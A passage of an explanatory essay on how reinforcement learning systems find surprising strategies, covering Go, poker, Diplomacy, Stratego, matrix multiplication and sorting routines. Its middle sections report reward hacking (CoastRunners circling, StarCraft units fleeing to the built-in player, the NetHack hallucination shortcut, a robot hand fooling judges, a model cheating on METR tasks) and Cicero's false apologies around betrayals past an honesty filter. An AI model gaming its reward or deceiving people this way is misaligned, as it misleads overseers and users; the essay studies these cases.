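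A beginner who plays only against a champion will lose every game. If every loss earns the same reward of −1, the beginner cannot use the reward to tell a slightly better move from a slightly worse one. Playing only against much weaker opponents causes the opposite problem, because almost any strategy wins.

In information theory, the result of a game between equal players carries one bit of information, the same as a fair coin toss. If one player wins 99% of the time, the result carries only about 0.08 bits on average.

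Self-play keeps games close without anyone having to find suitable opponents. Two random players are equally bad, so even a crude improvement, such as capturing a stone when possible, can change who wins. Once the network learns this, both sides do it, and winning requires something more. A trick that works only because the opponent misses the right reply stops working once the network learns that reply.

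Playing an equally strong opponent does not guarantee steady progress. A player can learn to beat its latest version but forget how to beat an older one. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who keeps switching to the move that beats its last one soon returns to the move it started with. To reduce this risk, the 2016 developers saved a copy of the self-play network every 500 training steps and chose opponents at random from these copies. They reported that this kept the network from adapting too narrowly to its current opponent.

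Self-play does not guarantee variety either. Both sides use the same knowledge, so they can overlook the same moves. An unsound strategy will keep winning if neither side finds the refutation, and the search may never examine that refutation if its prior probability is low. Random exploration makes finding it more likely but cannot guarantee it in a limited number of games.

### Conditions for discovery

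This explanation depends on several features that Go and chess have and many real problems lack, including exact rules. AlphaZero's developers told it how every piece moves and when a game ends, so its search could work out exactly which moves were legal and which position would follow from any sequence of them.

Sarah Dean (2026) notes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that DeepMind's later system MuZero learned to plan without being given the rules, and that the company applied it to Atari video games. Exact rules are therefore helpful but not necessary. However, a learned model can be wrong, and a search may then find a plan that works only in the model.

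Each simulation also has to take little time and computation. AlphaZero played 21 million training games of Go in 34 hours, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the games. If a game lasts about 150 moves, with 800 simulations for each move, that is roughly 2.5 trillion simulations. Few laboratory experiments could run at close to that scale, and a program limited to a hundred trials cannot use many of them on moves that look bad.

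Learned value estimates reduce computation by replacing long simulations with a single evaluation. In the 2016 version of AlphaGo, one evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as the average of many complete playouts by the self-play network, and it used 15,000 times less computation. AlphaGo still had to play millions of complete games to train the value network.

The result of each game must also be clear. In ordinary Go, as Jang explains on the Dwarkesh Podcast, people stop when they agree about which stones are dead, and play on if they disagree. Programs use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which let a computer score the final board without any agreement. Even in Go, developers had to remove a small element of human judgement before a program could play millions of games unsupervised. Where success is harder to define, the same training loop will improve whatever the score measures,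 even if that leads to an unintended solution.

The theory is strongest for games with two players, opposite interests and no hidden information. In such games, every position has a fixed value under perfect play, which the search can approximate. One-player problems have no opponent to make the task harder as the program improves. Games with hidden cards or several players raise other difficulties, because the best action can depend on what the others know or whom they decide to help.

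### Creation or uncovering

In the interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, Silver calls the self-play process, and not only the move, creative because its small discoveries build on one another. The worked example fits this description well. A small random change leads the search to try a move, the search results show that the move is useful, and training makes it part of the policy from which later searches start.

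A natural objection is that the quality of the shoulder hit at move 37 was settled before AlphaGo existed, and that the program merely uncovered it, much as a calculator uncovers another digit of pi. The rules of Go determine who would win from every position if both sides played perfectly, which is the starting point of Silver and colleagues' 2016 paper. With unlimited simulations, Monte Carlo tree search converges on perfect play.

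Dean, who teaches a reinforcement learning course at Cornell University, supports part of this view on technical grounds. She says that a search of all possible games could in principle solve Go exactly, as computers have solved checkers, and that "the only problem with Go is scale". She also broadly agrees with a DeepMind engineer who described AlphaGo as "really a very, very simple program", meaning that it combined existing methods on a very large scale with careful engineering. Her point is about how the developers built the program, and it is compatible with Lee's opinion that the result was creative.

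If a move implied by the rules cannot be creative, as the objection holds, then no human move in Go is creative either, including Lee's move 78 in the fourth game. The axioms of mathematics imply their theorems in the same way, yet people regard some proofs as highly creative. A critic could reply that people have intentions or insight that a program lacks. That may be true, but it is an argument about minds, and Go's fixed rules do not support it.

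Scale also matters more than the comparison with a calculator suggests. A calculator follows a known procedure that reaches the next digit in a reasonable time. Searching Go exhaustively would involve about 10^360 positions by Dean's estimate, so AlphaGo had to find good moves while examining almost none of them. But difficulty alone can't be the test of creativity either. A program that has solved checkers can play perfectly from its stored results, including moves that surprise a human champion, and few people would call that creative.

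Silver's argument has a similar weakness. Many ordinary computer procedures, including some methods of fitting a curve to data, make a long series of small changes and keep the ones that help. If accumulating small improvements were enough for creativity, all of these procedures would be creative. Silver avoids that conclusion by adding that the results are new and valuable to people, but whether a result is new to people depends on what they already know as well as on the process.

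Neither AlphaGo nor AlphaGo Zero was designed to depart from human play. AlphaGo Zero had no information about human games, so it could not distinguish a traditional corner sequence from one that nobody had played. Training reinforced either kind when it helped the program win. AlphaGo had an estimate of how likely a person was to play each move, but its selection rule used that estimate to give unlikely moves lower priority in the search.

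Dharna and colleagues argue that systems trained on reward can produce new knowledge rather than only fill in gaps between their training examples, a claim that does not depend on how anyone defines creativity. Self-play gives a good reason to agree in Go's case. AlphaGo Zero produced its own examples, and as it improved, its games reached positions that its earlier versions would hardly ever have reached. Even if the network only fills gaps between examples, those examples keep changing. This reasoning does not automatically apply to a language model, which may already assign some probability to the answers that reinforcement learning later makes common.

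The idea that programs uncover what the rules imply is more useful for predicting surprises than the idea that the process is creative. It suggests looking at the gap between human play and perfect play. Many people already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so self-play could run forever without finding a stronger strategy. In Go, people had refined their play for centuries but had no way to check it against perfect play, so the gap could have been large. A program that met the conditions for discovery had a good chance of finding stronger strategies.

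## Developers' accounts: bluffing, alliances and unintended solutions in other games

Anyone can check a surprising move in Go or chess with a stronger program. That is harder in poker, Diplomacy and most video games, where players hide information, form alliances or act in a simulated world that may contain bugs. Much of the evidence about these games therefore comes from the people who built the programs or played against them.

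In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues published a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their developers. They asked for stories through their professional networks and on social media, and wrote directly to some researchers who had told them one before. Sixteen accounts are new, and the other ten come from interviews, blog posts and papers. The collection mostly leaves out tests staged to see whether a system would deceive or threaten someone, so the behaviour generally turned up while researchers were working on something else.

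A collection like this can show that a behaviour occurs, and one well-described case is enough for some purposes, but it can't show how often the behaviour occurs. The call asked for cases in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", so nobody had a reason to submit a training run where nothing odd happened. Only four of the 26 accounts concern superhuman or optimal play, but that proportion reflects what the call asked for. Dharna and colleagues go too far when they write that the collection demonstrates that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI". Such behaviour may well be common, but 26 cases chosen because they were surprising would look much the same if it were rare.

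### Libratus and the very large bet

In January 2017, four professionals played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against Libratus and lost. Noam Brown, one of its two developers, said in a 2023 interview reprinted in the collection that Libratus sometimes bet around 10,000 dollars when the pot held only 100. A person might bet between 25 and 100 dollars, or 150 if feeling adventurous. He said a professional holding the second-best possible hand could sit for five minutes deciding whether to call.

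Strong players had ignored such overbets because they associated them with bad players, who go all in for no good reason. Brown says overbets work only with the right balance of hands.

Suppose the pot is $100 and all the cards have been dealt. The bettor has an unbeatable hand 40% of the time and a worthless one otherwise. The opponent always has a decent hand, which beats only the worthless ones. If the bettor bets $100, the opponent must risk $100 to win $200, so calling and folding are equally good when one bet in three is a bluff. If the bettor bets $10,000 instead, the opponent must risk $10,000 to win $10,100, so nearly half of the bets can be bluffs.

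| Bet, in dollars | Share of bets that are bluffs | How often the opponent should call | Bettor's average winnings, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 40 |
| 100 | 33% | 50% | 60 |
| 150 | 38% | 40% | 64 |
| 10,000 | 49.8% | 1% | about 80 |

The larger bet earns more because it lets the bettor win the pot with more of the worthless hands. This gain depends on betting with the right mix of unbeatable and worthless hands. If the bettor made the 10,000-dollar bet only with unbeatable hands, the opponent would always fold, and the bettor would average 40 dollars, the same as for not betting. A bettor who made it with every hand would lose an average of about 1,960 dollars per hand to an opponent who always called. Against the balanced mix, the opponent gains nothing from five minutes of thought, because calling and folding have the same average result.

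The example assumes that the opponent never holds the best hand. If the opponent might hold it, a huge bet can be a serious mistake, so the bettor has to choose the right situations. The result of the match is better evidence that Libratus was playing well than the professionals' discomfort, which Brown took as a sign of this, because people can also agonise over a bad bet that they have never seen before. The professionals lost even though they received a record at the end of each day of every hand Libratus had held, including those that would normally have stayed hidden.

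"Neural-network-based" is a poor label for Libratus because of how it got its blueprint, the precomputed strategy for a simplified version of poker. Brown and Sandholm (2017) write in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that they used a form of counterfactual regret minimisation. In this method, a program plays against itself and works out, at each decision, how much better or worse the other actions would have done. It adds up these differences, called regrets, and in later rounds more often chooses the actions with high total regret. In a two-player game with opposite interests, the average of its strategies approaches an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

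Libratus switched from the blueprint to real-time solving at the third betting round, then re-solved the rest of the hand after each later bet by its opponent. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) report in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that the blueprint took millions of processor-core hours to produce. Producing it resembles reinforcement learning, because the program improves through self-play and favours actions that do better, but it does not need a neural network.

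Libratus developed its basic strategy in a simplified game that no person played, and a balanced overbet would be just as sound against another computer. This casts doubt on one explanation of the overbets, from Dharna and colleagues, who write that Libratus shows how a strong system will exploit patterns in human expectations. The professionals' lack of practice with such bets probably increased Libratus's advantage, but the program did not need any information about this.

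### Alliances in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, unlike in two-player poker, players usually need allies to do well. Each player controls a European power in the years before the First World War. All players reveal their orders at the same time, so an ally can attack without warning. In a version called Gunboat Diplomacy, players may not talk and have to infer each other's intentions from the moves.

In 2022, Meta AI introduced Diplodocus, a program that plays the Gunboat version of Diplomacy. Its developers combined reinforcement learning with substantial information about human play. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop a related program, told Dharna and colleagues about strategies that experienced players would usually avoid.

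One concerned Germany, which people traditionally play with armies. Diplodocus built mainly fleets early in the game and used them to attack Scandinavia. Fleets could do little to defend Germany itself, so France had a chance to invade from the west. Most people playing France did not invade, Zijlstra says, because they thought a Germany with fleets was no threat to them.

This opening left Germany with no western defence, so it worked only if France did not attack. Advancing a rook's pawn in chess, by contrast, can be strong against every reply. French players who studied the program's games might learn to attack. They may also have been right not to, since a war with Germany could have lost them more than it gained. Zijlstra's account does not include results against players who knew what to expect, so it cannot settle whether attacking would have been better.

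In another game, Diplodocus, playing England, abandoned its whole homeland. People regard defending home territory as vital, because a power without any can't build new units. Diplodocus moved its forces to areas easier to hold, later recaptured the homeland and finished in a very strong position.

Zijlstra also describes a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home territories, which players would often treat as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support his, although the support had no tactical use. He took this as an offer of friendship and left himself a little exposed, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. A single game is not enough to determine whether training had reinforced this sequence of moves for its effect on opponents, or whether the program changed plans when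 Zijlstra left himself exposed.

Dharna and colleagues suggest a general reason why such play looks reckless to people. Reinforcement learning favours the strategy with the best average reward, while people often give extra weight to the worst case. For example, an opening that earns 60 points in half of the games and nothing in the rest averages 30, so training will favour it over one that earns 25 every time. Zijlstra's reaction fits this explanation. He now gives priority to safe areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia when under attack, which helped him match the program's results for a long time in one tournament. But he still won't play the full German opening, even though he suspects it would improve his average, because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he could otherwise do well in.

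Cicero, which Zijlstra helped develop, plays the full game and negotiates in ordinary language. Its developers set it to send messages that matched its plans. When Cicero was about to betray an ally, it often stopped writing to that player, and afterwards it sometimes apologised for not having seen the ally's message in time. Dharna and colleagues present this as an example of a system getting around a safeguard.

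According to Zijlstra, Cicero went silent because it generated several honest messages about its plan and a filter rejected them all, since sending them would have hurt its position. Both components were working as designed. He thinks the apology appeared because people in the training data often write something similar after a silence. If he is right, Cicero learned the false excuse by imitating people rather than through reinforcement learning. The excuse still misled people, and the ally would often forgive the betrayal as a mistake.

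### Hidden pieces in Stratego and Generals.io

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on their side of the board and tries to capture the opponent's Flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it fights another piece. Stratego has more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in Texas hold'em. The most successful methods for poker need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, which makes them impractical for Stratego.

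*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that learned Stratego by self-play, without any human games. One network arranges the pieces and another chooses moves. Early in training, a strong penalty kept both networks' choices varied, and the developers relaxed it gradually. When they relaxed it too fast, the choices became predictable, and the program stopped improving and was often easy to exploit.

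Another network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from these predictions and plays out the candidate moves in each. It then adjusts the probabilities of its moves and uses them to pick one at random. Renting the hardware to train the whole system would have cost less than $8,000.

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Sokota and colleagues paid him extra for each win or draw and told him that the program would not adapt to him, so he could keep using any weakness he found. These conditions make the result more convincing than a single game against an unprepared opponent, but a more systematic search might still find weaknesses, as researchers did in Go programs by training adversaries against them.

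The developers say Ataraxos differs from top human players in many ways. It more often puts valuable pieces near the front and the Flag in a back corner, a position people consider hard to defend. It uses some bluffs less often than people do, but plays others that people consider far too risky. When it is behind, it stalls and pesters its opponent so persistently that some players consider it rude.

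These are players' impressions, and the developers give no rates for the bluffs or the stalling. They did measure the setups, and found that Ataraxos surrounds its Flag with Bombs, a conventional defence, about two-thirds of the time. Because it trained without human games, it cannot have copied any of its setups, conventional or unconventional, from people.

*Artificial Generals Intelligence* (Straka and Schmid, 2025) describes an agent for Generals.io, an online game in which players expand across a partly hidden map and try to capture the enemy's base. The agent first imitated strong human players and then improved by self-play. Its developers report that it used feints and sidesteps "not seen even by the top players", and they give four replays as examples. The agent was still weaker than the best players, winning only about 10% of its games against those in the top five.

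In their early experiments, an agent trained by plain self-play, with a reward based only on wins and losses, attacked too much and lost to people who defended well. They added rewards for gaining land, armies and castles, and the new agent won 71.9% of its games against the plain one. A year later, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, again rewarded only wins and losses. With a different kind of network and far more computation, their agent beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. This reward therefore does not inevitably produce excessive aggression. The first agent might have become less aggressive with more training, or its design may have limited it.

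### High scores for the wrong behaviour

In all of these games, the developers wanted their systems to win, and the reward measured winning. In other cases, the reward measured something that usually accompanies success but can also occur without it.

The standard example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players try to finish ahead of the other boats and get extra points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers at OpenAI used the game's score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced. Their agent found a lagoon where three targets reappeared after each hit. It circled there, timing its turns to hit the targets just as they returned, while crashing into other boats, catching fire and travelling the wrong way. It never finished the race, but its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

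The score and the map together caused the circling. Extra points for targets would have measured progress reasonably well if each target had appeared only once. Dharna and colleagues think a slightly different layout would probably have prevented the circling, so developers cannot judge a reward without examining the environment where an agent will earn it.

The same flaw appeared in a set of small StarCraft II battles that researchers use to study teamwork. The designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units and their energy shields. Some enemies' shields regenerate, so agents learned to leave those enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover and shoot again.

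There is a mathematical way to stop this kind of loop, and Straka and Schmid used it for their land, army and castle rewards. The designer writes a function φ that gives every situation a value. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives a bonus of

γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where γ is a number, at most 1, that makes later rewards count a little less. Take γ as 1, and suppose φ rises by one point for each shield point the enemy loses. Removing 50 shield points earns 50. When the shield recovers, the agent loses 50, so the cycle earns nothing however often the agent repeats it. A bonus of this form does not change which strategies are best for the original reward. It would not have helped in CoastRunners, though, since the original reward there was the game score itself.

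In other StarCraft experiments, the agents received no such intermediate rewards. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls that the rewards went up as he had hoped, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers looked at the agents' behaviour, they saw the units running out of the area the training software controlled. Outside it, the game's built-in computer player took over, and it was good enough to win the battles.

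The most elaborate case comes from NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. To encourage exploration, they added rewards for what a language model judged to look like progress. The agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts. Earlier methods had all done worse, and had often failed completely.

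The researchers then looked at how the agent had succeeded. It stayed on the first level, hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. This made the game character hallucinate, so every monster kept changing its appearance at random. Eventually, a nearby monster would look like the Oracle, and the software that checked for success accepted it.

Earlier agents had used the same flawed check without finding this shortcut. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that their agent explored better and so encountered rarer parts of the game. This is plausible, though they did not test it directly. If they are right, a reward that worked well with weaker agents may still fail with a stronger one.

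### Hide-and-seek, one patch at a time

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, agents developed both useful strategies and exploits. Two teams of agents played in a simulated space with movable blocks, ramps and walls. The developers rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them, and gave the hiders a head start.

At first, the ground extended forever in every direction. The hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards with it, always keeping it between themselves and the seekers, who could never catch them. The developers enclosed the space and added a penalty for leaving it.

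The strategies then became more like what the developers had hoped for. Hiders pushed blocks into doorways and locked them in place. Seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. In a later stage, seekers took a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it across the floor to the hiders' shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. Hiders discovered that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle would pass through the wall and out of the game, where no seeker could use it.

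Developers usually find such exploits by watching the agents, and then change either the reward or the environment. Dharna and colleagues record several repairs.

| Setting | Unintended solution | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | Hiders ran away forever behind a wall | Boundary walls and a penalty for leaving |
| StarCraft II | Units left the area so that the built-in player took over | New boundary rules that kept the built-in player out |
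| Pokémon Red | An agent rewarded for seeing new screens stayed beside moving water and flowers | A higher threshold for counting a screen as new |
| Simulated robot hand | The hand moved between the camera and an object, so that human judges thought it was holding the object | Visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth |

Each repair removed one exploit that the developers already knew about. In hide-and-seek, the agents found others afterwards.

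### Where the designers' intention comes in

Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation process produces both the brilliant strategies and the exploits. Hide-and-seek supports their argument, because agents received the same reward for blocking a doorway as for pushing a ramp through a wall, and training reinforced both. The reward did not depend on whether developers would be pleased or embarrassed by the behaviour.

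Ataraxos's search normally has to stay close to the choices of its move network. When the developers removed that restriction, the program's Elo rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 that the network achieved without any search. The search was still maximising its estimates, as it did when it helped to beat Niemeijer, but it had found moves that worked against the quirks of its own simulated opponent and failed against other opponents.

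Methods other than reinforcement learning also produce unintended solutions. In a 2002 experiment in the collection, an evolutionary search was supposed to design an electronic circuit that produced a steady wave. Instead, it arranged the components into a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers.

Overbetting works in any poker room, but nobody can ride a box across a real floor by pushing on themselves. This difference matters only to people who, like the developers, care whether what a program learns is useful outside the simulator. Someone looking for errors in the physics software would count box surfing as a success and the blocked doorways as a waste of time.

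Developers' intentions are sometimes unclear even to a reader who knows what they asked for. Sumeet Batra and colleagues were looking for as many ways as possible for a simulated humanoid to move, and they removed the rule that ended a trial when it fell over. The humanoid then fell over and slid along on its hips with its feet almost entirely off the ground. Dharna and colleagues list this as an exploited weakness of the environment. But Batra's team had asked for variety and had removed the rule to see what would happen, so it is at least as reasonable to call the behavior a success.

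People who write rules for human games face the same problem. Competitive Stratego forbids players from endlessly chasing a piece through the same positions, and the main playing site declares a draw after 200 moves without a battle. These rules stop players from avoiding defeat in ways that the basic rules allow but that would spoil the game. Ataraxos stalls without breaking the added rules, so whether its stalling is good defence or poor sportsmanship depends on what people want from the game.

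### When developers want the exploits

Game companies employ testers to look for exploits, and reinforcement learning can do part of that work. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at Electronic Arts on a pre-release version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. They trained an attacking player to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper. The agent had the same controls as a person and could act only once every five frames, so that people could reproduce whatever it found.

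The developers also counted how often each exploit appeared, which a collection of stories cannot show. They first ran ordinary training 20 times from different random starting points. Nine runs ended with one type of shot from the left of the goal, and the other 11 ended with a backhand from the right. The same exploit can therefore recur reliably, and repeated training may find very few of the exploits that exist.

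To get more varied strategies, Fuchs and colleagues trained agents one after another and changed the reward each time. Once an agent had settled on a way of scoring, later agents got no reward for the same type of shot from within two metres of the same place. A sequence of ten agents took 14 hours on one computer. The agents in two such sequences found both original strategies and eight more.

Six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. The experiment used an outdated version of the game that still had those exploits, so it shows that the method can rediscover known problems, not that it caught new ones before release. The developers were surprised that some agents scored without taking a shot. This caused an error in the researchers' software, which required every goal to have a shot.

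The agents' results did not show the company which strategies were exploits. A way of scoring that works 90% of the time might exploit a flaw in the goalkeeper or be a skill that the designers want to reward, and Fuchs and colleagues leave a human expert to decide which.

The same decision can greatly change a language model's measured ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR reported that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Running more tests would not close that gap, because it comes from different definitions of success.

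## Checkable results in science: algorithms, proofs and plasma control

In parts of mathematics and engineering, people agree beforehand on how to test a result, whereas game developers often had to decide afterwards whether an agent's trick counted as success. For example, a computer can check whether a method for multiplying matrices gives the right product. The same check applies whether the method came from reinforcement learning, another kind of search or a person, so researchers can compare methods from all three.

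### Matrix multiplication as a game

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Multiplying two 2 by 2 matrices the usual way takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven multiplications and some extra additions. The saving matters because each entry can itself be a large block of numbers, and multiplying two blocks takes much more work than adding them. A 4 by 4 matrix is a 2 by 2 grid of 2 by 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64.

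Fawzi and colleagues built AlphaTensor to look for better methods of this kind. It plays a game on a tensor, here a three-dimensional array of numbers. For 2 by 2 matrices A and B with product C, the array has 4 × 4 × 4 cells, one for each combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of C. A cell starts at 1 if the product of its entries of A and B is one of the terms summed to give its entry of C, and at 0 otherwise. Eight cells start at 1. For 4 by 4 matrices, the array has 16 × 16 × 16 cells, and 64 start at 1.

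A move consists of three lists of coefficients, u, v and w. The list u defines a combination of A's entries and v a combination of B's. The algorithm multiplies the two combinations, and w sets how much of the result goes into each entry of C. The game then subtracts

uᵢ × vⱼ × wₖ

from the cell at position (i, j, k). The player tries to reach an array of zeros. If it succeeds, the moves add up to exactly the matrix product, so they form a correct algorithm with one multiplication per move.

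One of Strassen's seven multiplications shows why the game is hard. It multiplies (a₁₁ + a₂₂) by (b₁₁ + b₂₂) and adds the result to both c₁₁ and c₂₂. As a move, this turns two of the eight 1s into 0s and six 0s into −1s, leaving 12 nonzero cells, four more than at the start. The usual method clears one cell per move. A player that judged positions by counting nonzero cells would reject Strassen's move, even though it is part of a method that uses the fewest multiplications possible for this size.

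AlphaTensor loses one point for each move. If it reaches the move limit before finishing, it loses further points based on an upper bound on the number of moves still needed, so it cannot improve its score by leaving the game unfinished.

For most sizes of interest, the player has more than a trillion possible moves at each step, compared with a few hundred in Go. The network therefore proposes a sample of moves, and the tree search examines only those. Training on both the target problem and five million random arrays with known solutions worked much better than training on either alone, even though the random arrays had different properties from the target.

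The developers also rewrote the target in about 100,000 random coordinate systems and had AlphaTensor play in all of them. A solution in any one converts back to the original problem, so the program had to find a short solution only once. For the same reason, they made its value estimates optimistic, so the search rated a position by the better results it might lead to instead of the average result. In Go, an opponent could exploit this optimism, but AlphaTensor's game has no opponent.

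### From 49 multiplications to 47

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 by 4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, which uses only 0 and 1 and sets 1 + 1 = 0. As far as Fawzi and colleagues knew, nobody had improved on Strassen's 49 for this size in about 50 years. The percentage saved grows when a computer repeatedly splits larger matrices into blocks and applies the method at each level. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, six levels use 47⁶ multiplications, about 22% fewer than the 49⁶ in Strassen's method.

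The 47-multiplication method does not work for ordinary numbers. For those, AlphaTensor only matched Strassen's 49 multiplications for 4 by 4 matrices, although it found more than 14,000 essentially different ways to do so. It did better on some rectangular sizes, such as multiplying a 4 by 5 matrix by a 5 by 5 matrix, where it reduced the count from 80 to 76.

A program with fewer multiplications is not always faster. In another experiment, Fawzi and colleagues added the measured running time on a particular processor to the reward. The resulting algorithms used as many multiplications as Strassen's two-level method and more additions, but they ran faster because the software that translated them for the processor could combine the steps efficiently. Algorithms tuned for one type of processor did less well on another.

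AlphaTensor's developers used it to find ways of multiplying a vector by a skew-symmetric matrix, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. They noticed a pattern in its solutions for sizes 3 to 6, extended it to every size and proved that the general method worked. For large matrices, this method needs about half as many multiplications as the earlier ones.

### Other methods catch up

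Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* reports that, three days after the AlphaTensor paper came out, two researchers in Austria improved one of its results with a conventional computer search. AlphaTensor had reduced the number of multiplications used for 5 by 5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96. Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z₂⁵ˣ⁵*, reduced it to 95.

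Kauers and Moosbauer's method starts from any correct algorithm and makes random changes that keep it correct. Suppose two multiplications share a factor p. One adds p × q to x, and the other adds p × r to y. The algorithm can instead add p × (q + r) to x, then subtract p × r from x and add it to y. The totals are the same. They call this change a flip. After many flips, the program can occasionally merge some of the multiplications and save one. *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (2022) reports that this random walk matched the best known multiplication counts for every size up to 5 and improved four of them.

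For 5 by 5 matrices, Kauers and Moosbauer started from AlphaTensor's algorithm, which gave a better result than starting from the standard one, as Kauers and Wood (2025) note in *Consequences of the Moosbauer-Poole Algorithms*. For 4 by 4 matrices, they started from the standard algorithm, which uses 64 multiplications, and found one that uses 47 and differs from AlphaTensor's. They already knew that 47 was possible, which may have encouraged them to keep looking, but the random walk did not use that information.

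Kauers and Moosbauer could describe their procedure in a few lines. AlphaTensor, by contrast, was "really hard to reproduce" according to *OpenTensor* (Sun and Li, 2024), because it depended on many technical tricks and its developers had not released the source code. Sun and Li's rebuilt version also found efficient algorithms, which is independent evidence that the training method works.

Random walks have since produced further records. Jakob Moosbauer and Michael Poole made the search smaller by considering only algorithms with certain symmetries, and reached 93 multiplications for 5 by 5 matrices and 153 for 6 by 6. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (2026) lists several later extensions of the method, and none of those it describes uses reinforcement learning.

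In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Hassabis compared this to move 37, but *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as an evolutionary search like FunSearch.

In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) then used a known symmetry of matrix multiplication to remove the complex numbers. Their version works in any arithmetic except those where 1 + 1 = 0, such as arithmetic modulo 2. They mention in a footnote that someone had announced a similar result before AlphaEvolve.

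| Matrices | Multiplications | Arithmetic | How it was found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 49 | Any | By hand (Strassen's method, used twice) | Fawzi and colleagues |
| 4 by 4 | 47 | Modulo 2 | Reinforcement learning | Fawzi and colleagues |
| 4 by 4 | 47 | Modulo 2 | Random walk from the standard method | Kauers and Moosbauer |
| 4 by 4 | 48 | Complex numbers | Evolutionary search with language models | Dumas and colleagues |
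| 4 by 4 | 48 | Any in which 1 + 1 is not 0 | Symmetry applied to AlphaEvolve's result | Dumas and colleagues |
| 5 by 5 | 96 | Modulo 2 | Reinforcement learning | Fawzi and colleagues |
| 5 by 5 | 95 | Modulo 2 | Random walk from AlphaTensor's result | Kauers and Moosbauer |
| 5 by 5 | 93 | Any | Random walk with symmetry | Kauers and Wood |

These counts cover only methods that also work when the entries are blocks. According to a footnote in the AlphaEvolve paper, quoted in the online discussion *New 4x4 algorithm found*, 4 by 4 methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they did not work when applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

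The practical value of the new method is still uncertain. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduces the other operations that accompany the 48 multiplications to 204, but does not claim that the result runs faster. Theorists also study the exponent that describes how the work grows as matrices become extremely large. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) lowers the best known value to 2.371177, whereas repeated use of the 48-multiplication method gives about 2.79. AlphaEvolve helped design a better optimisation method for a problem that mathematicians had already formulated, and according to the paper, large further gains will probably need new mathematical ideas.

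### AlphaDev's sorting routines

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) applied the same approach to short computer programs. Its system, AlphaDev, built a program by adding one processor instruction per move. The reward depended on whether the program sorted test inputs correctly and on how fast or short it was. AlphaDev reduced a routine for sorting three numbers from 18 instructions to 17, and one for five numbers from 46 to 42. The routines became part of a widely used C++ library.

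The three-number routine first ensured that B was no larger than C, then calculated the smallest of A, B and C. After the first step, the smaller of A and B is always the smallest of the three, so AlphaDev could leave out an instruction. The shortcut is easy to follow in hindsight, but programmers had missed it in heavily used code.

Critics soon reached similar results by other means. The computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos reported that the language model GPT-4 suggested removing the same instruction after a few prompts. Cassio Neri presented a better routine in the note *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. Their results weaken any claim that such savings require reinforcement learning. But Papailiopoulos already knew that the routine contained a spare instruction, which AlphaDev's developers did not know when they began.

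### AlphaProof and practice on variants

AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a game. The position is what remains to be proved, each move is a proof step, and the game ends when nothing is left to prove. Lean checks every step, so AlphaProof gets no reward for an argument that sounds convincing but is invalid.

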